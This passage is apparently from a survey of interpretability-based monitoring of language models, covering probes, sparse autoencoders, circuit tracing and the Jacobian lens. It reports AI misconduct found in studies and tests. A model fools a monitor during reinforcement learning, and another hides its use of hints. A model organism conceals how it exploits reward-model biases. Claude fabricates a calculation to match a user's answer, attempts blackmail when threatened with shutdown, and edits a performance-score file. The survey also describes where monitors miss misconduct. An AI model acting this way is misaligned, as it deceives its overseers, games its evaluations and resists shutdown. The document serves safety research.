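A probe gives every token a score, but an operator needs one score for the whole transcript. Suppose the example probe reads a four-token reply and scores its tokens −2.5, −1.5, 4.5 and −2.5. Only the third token looks deceptive. A monitor that averages the scores would get −0.5, or a probability of 0.38, and let the reply through, while one that takes the maximum would get 4.5, or 0.99, and flag it.

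Attention pooling learns which tokens to take seriously. It uses a second list of trained weights, q, and computes a weighted average of the token scores s:

score = Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

Let the tokens' activations be (1, 1, 3), (1, 0, 1), (4, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and let q be (1, 0, 0). The third token then gets 87% of the weight, and the score is about 3.6.

With 96 more harmless tokens like the last one, the suspicious token's share of the weight falls to 17%. Each harmless token gets little weight, but together they outweigh the suspicious one.

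| Pooling method | Probability, 4 tokens | Probability, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attention over the whole text | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Attention within each run of four tokens, then the maximum | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Taking the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely as harmless texts get longer. If one harmless token in 10,000 gets a high score by chance, a harmless 1,000-token text has about a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 100,000-token text is almost certain to cause one.

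### What broke in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but people give Gemini whole code repositories, so the researchers also tested the probes on attack requests placed within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts they used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

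| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum within each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so dilution caused nearly all of its failure on long ones. Probes that relied on maxima caught almost every long attack but also flagged many harmless prompts. Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

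The researchers chose the rolling-window design, which applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A small neural network processes the activations first, and ten "heads", or separate sets of attention weights, can then each detect a different pattern. The design handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 designs. The resulting design relied on maxima in a similar way and did about as well.

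This fixed the problem with length, but other differences between training and use remained. The chosen probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns, and 42.46% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. The study is good evidence that probes can work at the scale of a commercial product. It is weaker evidence for using them as a backup to written reasoning, because these probes detect attacks in users' prompts. Experts can usually agree on what counts as an attack, but labelling a model's own intentions is much harder.

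### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) applies probes to the model's own misconduct. The company tested three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. The rates are high partly because Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem, but also recognising a test and reasoning about hidden tests, which many people wouldn't call cheating.

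The researchers found the signal by taking the difference in mean activations between simple synthetic code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computer chips to do well on speed tests at the expense of other work. Another was about an image-processing system that stored information for later use by hiding it in a signal people could barely see. Neither passage is about the kind of code in the training examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general, such as gaming a measure.

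That makes it less likely that the probe learned a quirk of the code, but it doesn't fully support the title's claim about what models know. The passages describe cheating by someone else, so a direction that responds to them may also respond when a model reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it. To show that the probe detects the model's own conduct, researchers need to compare runs where the model cheats with runs where it only discusses cheating.

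Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss. The company has a commercial interest in this result because its customer platform includes monitors for models in use.

### Learning the wrong cue

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers intended. In the three-number example, suppose the first number rises when someone has told the model to deceive, and the second falls when the model says something false. The two always changed together in training, but the first changed more, so the probe gave it more weight. A lie that nobody asked for might then have the activation (1, 0, 1), which gets a probability of only 0.18. An honest answer given despite a deceptive instruction, at (3, 1, 1), gets 0.82. The probe gets both cases wrong, even though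 it separated the training examples perfectly.

Probes trained on instructed deception do seem to have this problem. In a control experiment described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes separated honest instructions from deceptive ones even though the replies made no claims and so could not be lies. In a game where models could lie, such probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

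von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes more systematically. They asked three models about basic facts, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies them, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses. Most probes separated true answers from false ones well, but a probe could have done that just by recognising the character's system prompt. So the researchers placed both answers under the same character's prompt. In another test they made the false answer the obedient one. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

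| Probe (on Llama 3.3 70B) | AUROC, own prompts | AUROC, shared prompt | AUROC, obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it means the probe systematically scored the true answers as more deceptive. Such a probe was probably tracking disobedience. Seven of the eight probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test. The eighth, another of Apollo's, was built from a single pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?" and did badly on the characters.

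Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this with a better training set. They used simple facts, but added questions for which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each reply by whether it was true. Obedient replies to those questions were false, so obedience was a less useful shortcut. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training set to pass it, but the improvement on the characters is better evidence that the new training set helped. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers shared a character's prompt.

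These tests count a character's false claims as lies, although a model playing an astrologer isn't trying to fool anyone. A more relevant test for a fallback monitor is whether probes catch lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports separate results for instructed and spontaneous deception. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception, but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous, so a combined score would have hidden the failure.

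More varied training data may help. In SHADE-Arena, the agents were also instructed to pursue a secret goal, but Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it started pursuing that goal as innocent. The prompt already contained the instruction during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised many false alarms. The researchers also tested their probes on models developed in China, using politically sensitive questions that the models sometimes answered falsely without being told to lie. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. That is much better than the near-chance results on spontaneous deception, but the test was easier because it used only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

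A shift in subject matter alone can make a probe less accurate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, with the same model. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.753. A probe's score on examples held back from the training set is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in use. Researchers need to test the probe on data from other sources, preferably including cases where the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer.

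### Readable information and used information

A probe that passes such tests shows that a simple calculation can recover the property from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property. Researchers can investigate this by steering the model along the probe's direction and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried this with probes for hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. In larger models, the probes could detect a signal before the model had written anything. But steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the false answers in any of seven models. This is strong evidence against using the probe to control the model, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, because steering away from hallucination can't supply a correct answer that the model lacks.

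A monitor can be useful for detecting misconduct even if the property it measures has no effect on the model's behaviour. But the correlation between that property and misconduct may then be less stable, and it may disappear if training changes how the model reaches a decision.

The property a probe detects may not be about the model that acted. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 without access to Gemini's internal computation, so it must have relied on evidence in the transcript, as a text monitor would. Despite the high AUROC, the probe caught only 18.9% of the positive cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

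Larger probes make it harder to tell whether the model or the probe worked out the information. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, but one of FAR.AI's designs is itself a small transformer, which could work out that a statement is false from facts elsewhere in the activations. Such a probe can still be used to catch falsehoods, but its success is weak evidence that the model had already represented the statement as a lie.

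### A probe finds what someone labelled

As a fallback, probes are limited mainly because someone has to define the misconduct and collect examples of it before a probe can find it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that almost no examples can be confidently labelled as strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They contrast a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor or just picked up a habit, and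 whether its behaviour should be labelled strategic deception depends on which.

Developers could use the chain of thought to decide how to label each training example. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but that may change as models improve. The labelled examples would also mostly be ones that a text monitor can already catch, as with test cases found by reading suspicious traces.

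Having few examples of misconduct is the easier part of the problem. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten examples of dishonesty. For the best designs, using 340 honest examples instead of matching the number of dishonest ones raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average. In a separate test on spam, doubling the set with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but expanding the set ten or twenty times this way made the probes worse. A developer that catches a new kind of misconduct a few times could therefore soon start monitoring for it, though both tasks were simpler than detecting a scheming agent.

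Misconduct that nobody has seen or imagined is harder to probe for. One option is to make the label very broad. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried the follow-up question "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?", which would cover almost any misconduct. On BashArena, a second set of agent tasks with long transcripts, broad questions caused false alarms, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead, which worked because they knew what the agents were hiding.

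A model's individual neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. This method needed no labelled examples, but someone still had to choose which neurons to watch.

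## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Unlike probes, which can find only what someone has labelled, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of a model's activations, and it produces a long list of directions. They then work out what each direction stands for. Circuit tracing maps how such directions affect one another as the model produces an answer. These tools come closest to reverse-engineering a model, and in principle they could reveal misconduct that nobody thought to look for.

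### Rewriting an activation as a few features

If networks do store concepts in superposition, each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. An activation is then a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present, and only a few are present at any one token. An SAE is meant to recover that sum. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

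Encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x is the activation and z lists how active each of the m features is. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. Typically, m is 16 to 64 times the number of entries in x. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

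The second part should separate concepts that share directions. Suppose activations have two numbers and three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The decoder could rebuild this exactly from 2 units of the third direction, or from 1.2 units of the first and 1.6 of the second. The penalty is 2λ for the first option and 2.8λ for the second, so training favours the option that uses only the concept actually present.

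The penalty can also favour the wrong explanation. If the first two concepts nearly always appear together at strength 1, the penalty is about 1.4λ for one merged feature pointing between them and 2λ for two separate features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes another distortion, in which narrow features take over part of a broader one. This can leave a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

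### Whether the features match real concepts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were far rarer than others, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

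Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were the most common ones. This bias is a problem for a safety tool, because a plan to disable monitoring is probably among the rarest things a model represents. But when every direction was equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which they held part of the SAE at or near random values.

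| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores clearly can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but they also don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. One of the baselines let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target quite different from that starting point, so this baseline leaves plenty of room for learning.

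### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on one set of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and tested them on other jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

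The linear probe outperformed the SAE-based detectors on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The team had expected the SAEs to have an advantage there, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than a probe that can use every number in the activation. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its training data, while one that used about 20 did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

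Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information when it reconstructed the model's activations. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept.

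The features did help find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts simply detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison. This also helped the probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Google DeepMind then made SAE research a lower priority, an early step in the pragmatic turn described above.

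Other work mostly agrees. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in difficult conditions where they thought SAEs should help. Adding SAE-based detectors to a collection of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results, and simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they built a strong baseline. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reported a training method that improved results on unfamiliar data, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

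The most favourable recent evidence comes from simpler tasks. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) used SAE features to label each token of a response with one of seven business topics as small Gemma models wrote it. Detectors that used raw activations matched these results only when they were several times larger. The paper also cites a deployment at Rakuten, where SAE-based detectors found personal data in real traffic and transferred to that traffic better than other probes. Topics and personal data come up constantly, which gives an SAE many chances to learn them, so these results are a poor guide to how well SAEs would detect hidden misconduct.

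Research on SAEs has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant that averages over a conversational turn. But if a developer already knows what it wants to detect and has examples, a probe is usually better. SAEs are still useful for exploration, because they can help a developer decide what to look for.

### From features to a circuit

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model got from there to the next point. Ameisen and colleagues use a related tool, the transcoder, which predicts the output of a multilayer perceptron from its input by way of sparse features. In their cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

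aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the activation entering layer l, aₗ lists its active features, and ŷₗ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity.

The researchers then build an attribution graph, which shows how the model arrived at one particular token:

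1. They replace the perceptrons with the transcoders. In a small 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which left out the easiest ones.
2. They correct the replacement for the prompt they are studying. They add back whatever the transcoders got wrong as "error nodes", and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
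3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions.
4. They remove features with little influence on the output, counting indirect routes. Suppose the output gets 30% of its input directly from feature A and 70% from feature B, and B gets 60% of its own input from A. The influence of A is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes.
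5. They group similar features by hand, then test the result on the original model by suppressing or adding groups of features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

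The last step is essential because a replacement model can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders replaced a computation with several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual sparsity penalties could encourage this. A graph could therefore mislead someone checking written reasoning by showing that a model went directly to the answer when it had carried out each step it wrote.

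Interventions can also give misleading results. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single transcoder feature had no effect in most cases, because the features are highly redundant. A feature can therefore be part of a mechanism even if removing it alone changes nothing, which is one reason to suppress related features together.

### Arithmetic with a suggested answer

Features can help show whether written reasoning contributes to an answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had two small Pythia models reason in writing about school mathematics problems. They then took features from those runs and inserted them into runs without written reasoning. This made the answers significantly more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model.

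An attribution graph can show more precisely where a written step came from. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases, in one of which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

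The third case again required cos(23423), which the model then had to multiply by 5. This time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph, the value 0.8 depended on features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5. The model had divided the user's answer by 5 to find a cosine that would produce it.

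Lindsey and colleagues checked this account in two ways. First, they suppressed each important group of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to answer 0.8, and suppressing any group weakened the groups that depended on it. Second, they changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer. On the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 was 8, despite some second-guessing.

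The suppression experiments are good evidence that the model worked backwards in this case. The second check, which needed no access to the model's internals, would have been enough to show that the suggestion determined the answer. The graph added the intermediate steps, including the division that the model never wrote down. It did not show why the model used the suggestion, because the method doesn't explain how attention patterns form. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem was artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find. An auditor with an unfamiliar transcript would not have these advantages.

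They had similar prior knowledge when they studied a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to keep this secret. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed that formatting. The model often exploited the biases by adding an unrequested rhyme to its poems, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden goal could still look for other features that are always active when a model plays the assistant.

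### Silent hints in Gemma 3 1B

Transcoders can also help find changes that training made to a model. In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without.

Singhal and Kumar then ran this model's activations through transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma. Wherever the transcoders could no longer reproduce the activations well, training had presumably added new computation. An auditor could repeat this check after each round of training without training new transcoders.

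The poorly reproduced activations were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, near the end of the model. Two features in earlier layers were active on every tested prompt in the trained model and on none in the original. Singhal and Kumar suggest that these features may be part of the mechanism that hides the use of hints. However, the features can identify answers that relied on a hint only if they are inactive on prompts without one.

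The pattern of errors was also nearly the same for right and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints regardless of their content. But the correlation would also be high if most of the change had nothing to do with hints, and another of their results suggests this. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders could not distinguish it from harmless changes in format. The method detected that training had altered the model and roughly where, but not that the model was concealing hints.

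### Why these tools suit audits better than live monitoring

Circuit tracing takes a lot of human work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. They report gaining satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains only one token, so reading a graph for every token in a 1,000-token trace would take at least 1,000 hours. An auditor therefore has to guess which tokens matter.

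*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns in the graphs that predict faulty reasoning, so that software could check the graphs instead of people. This could save labour but would still require a lot of computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing remains computationally demanding for long chains of reasoning.

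Circuit tracing takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the transcoders takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each full graph then requires roughly one backward pass through the model for every active feature. Their largest transcoder for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token text would need about 235,000 backward passes. Researchers can reduce this number by following only the most influential features, but a linear probe needs just one weighted sum per token.

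Even a resource-intensive graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. The largest Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and errors can be largest on the inputs that matter most. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. An attacker might use unusual text like this, and a model's own reasoning could also become harder for transcoders to reproduce if it drifts from ordinary English.

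The missing explanation of attention causes problems even on ordinary prompts. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question and left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap because many tests of unfaithful reasoning use multiple-choice questions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

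Many of these weaknesses are tolerable in an audit, because the auditor can choose a few suspicious tokens, spend days on them, and use interventions to test hypotheses drawn from the graph. Outside researchers can do this too on popular open-weight models, with the software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). But Lindsey and colleagues think their method is quite likely to miss important computation, so finding nothing suspicious could justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model is safe.

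Extracting SAE features takes much less computation than building full graphs, and Mallagundla and Patel did it while the model was writing. To monitor for misconduct, though, someone would have to choose which features to watch, and one concept may be spread over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Feature labels can also be wrong. Even in simple addition, the researchers at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A monitor that relied on a mislabelled feature could miss the behaviour it was supposed to catch without its operator ever finding out.

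## Methods that translate activations into words

With a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. The methods that gained the most ground in 2026 avoid this step by turning an activation directly into words, without a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. The three main methods differ greatly in how much they can express, how much computation they need and how often they produce false details.

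### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token. This works fairly well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones, because models don't represent concepts the same way in every layer.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it records how much each number in the final vector would change if each number in the middle-layer activation changed slightly. The lens uses an average of many Jacobians:

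Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here hₗ,t is the activation at layer l and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. E averages over these token pairs in 1,000 short texts. W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model would, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the rows of Jₗ are (0, 1) and (2, 0), and W gives "web" the weights (1, 0) and "spider" the weights (0, 1). For the activation (3, 1), Jₗhₗ is (1, 6), so before rescaling "web" scores 1 and "spider" scores 6. The logit lens would skip Jₗ and rank "web" first, because "web" would score 3 and "spider" 1.

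A derivative from a single text reflects how that text uses a concept. Averaging over many texts identifies the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, so the lens can detect a concept that the model isn't about to mention. Another alternative, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output. On two-step questions, it tends to show the answer from early layers onwards and miss the intermediate step, which is the part most useful for monitoring.

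Computing the lens takes one backward pass per text for each number in the final vector. With vectors of 5,000 numbers and 1,000 texts, that is five million short passes, but a developer computes the lens only once per model. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens computed from even ten texts worked better than the older methods. Reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding step. A research engineer's post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, found that running the lens while a model writes adds almost no overhead if the lens checks only a small set of words.

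### What the lens found in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked near the top of the lens's output, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. After such swaps on 50 two-step questions, the model's first choice was the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

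The directions for words explain at most about 10% of the variation in activations but have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers split the representation of a concept into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part typically carried only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

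They compare these representations to a global workspace, a neuroscientific theory in which the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised processes, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Some computation bypasses the workspace, which matters more for monitoring. When they swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" while the model handled a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Misconduct that training had made routine might bypass the workspace in the same way.

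Suppressing the most active word directions hurt the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it could write out its working. This suggests that written reasoning and the workspace can partly substitute for each other. If so, a model that writes less would have to keep more of its intermediate steps in the workspace, where the lens, used as a backup monitor, might detect them.

Invited commentaries on Gurnee and colleagues' paper, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, include an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. The blog post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, but Gurnee and colleagues had not established whether small models have a comparable workspace. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens clearly finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too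 much into explanations made after seeing the results.

The researchers also used the lens in safety audits. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic" as the model made the change.

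The lens also detected the secret in the model organism that exploits biases in reward models. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in lists of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

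### Single words and their limits

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words are related. A list containing "user" and "deceive" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user or that it suspects the user of deceiving it. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readings in later layers make no sense either.

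Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. This lens can read out "blackmail" as a whole word. For the oracle lens, they trained two more models to find phrases that together account for an activation. Applied to the sign-off of an email in the blackmail test, it produced "personal leverage over him". On average, its phrases explained 31% of the variation in the rescaled activations, so the lens misses most of what the activations contain.

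In October 2026, Anthropic described an improvement called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token equal weight, even though some tokens give very noisy derivatives. The new version groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The researchers also changed how they calculate the derivatives and filtered out irrelevant words that kept appearing. The J++ lens revealed intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more computation than using the original, but it also can't express how concepts relate.

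### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" (Karvonen et al., *Activation Oracles*, 2025). The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. Just after the oracle's second layer, the software rescales each activation to match the size of the vector at its placeholder and inserts it there. The oracle then processes the activations along with the question.

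*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the three kinds of task in the standard training recipe:

- The oracle answers open questions about conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For example, if the instruction was to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, the question might be how the assistant engages the user.
- It answers questions with two possible answers, which test whether it can classify what the activations represent.
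- It receives activations from ordinary web text and predicts the words that came before or after them. This needs no labels.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Training took only 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. They trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary chat model, then used it to audit fine-tuned versions of that model without retraining it. Auditors need this kind of generalisation to look for goals that nobody has discovered yet.

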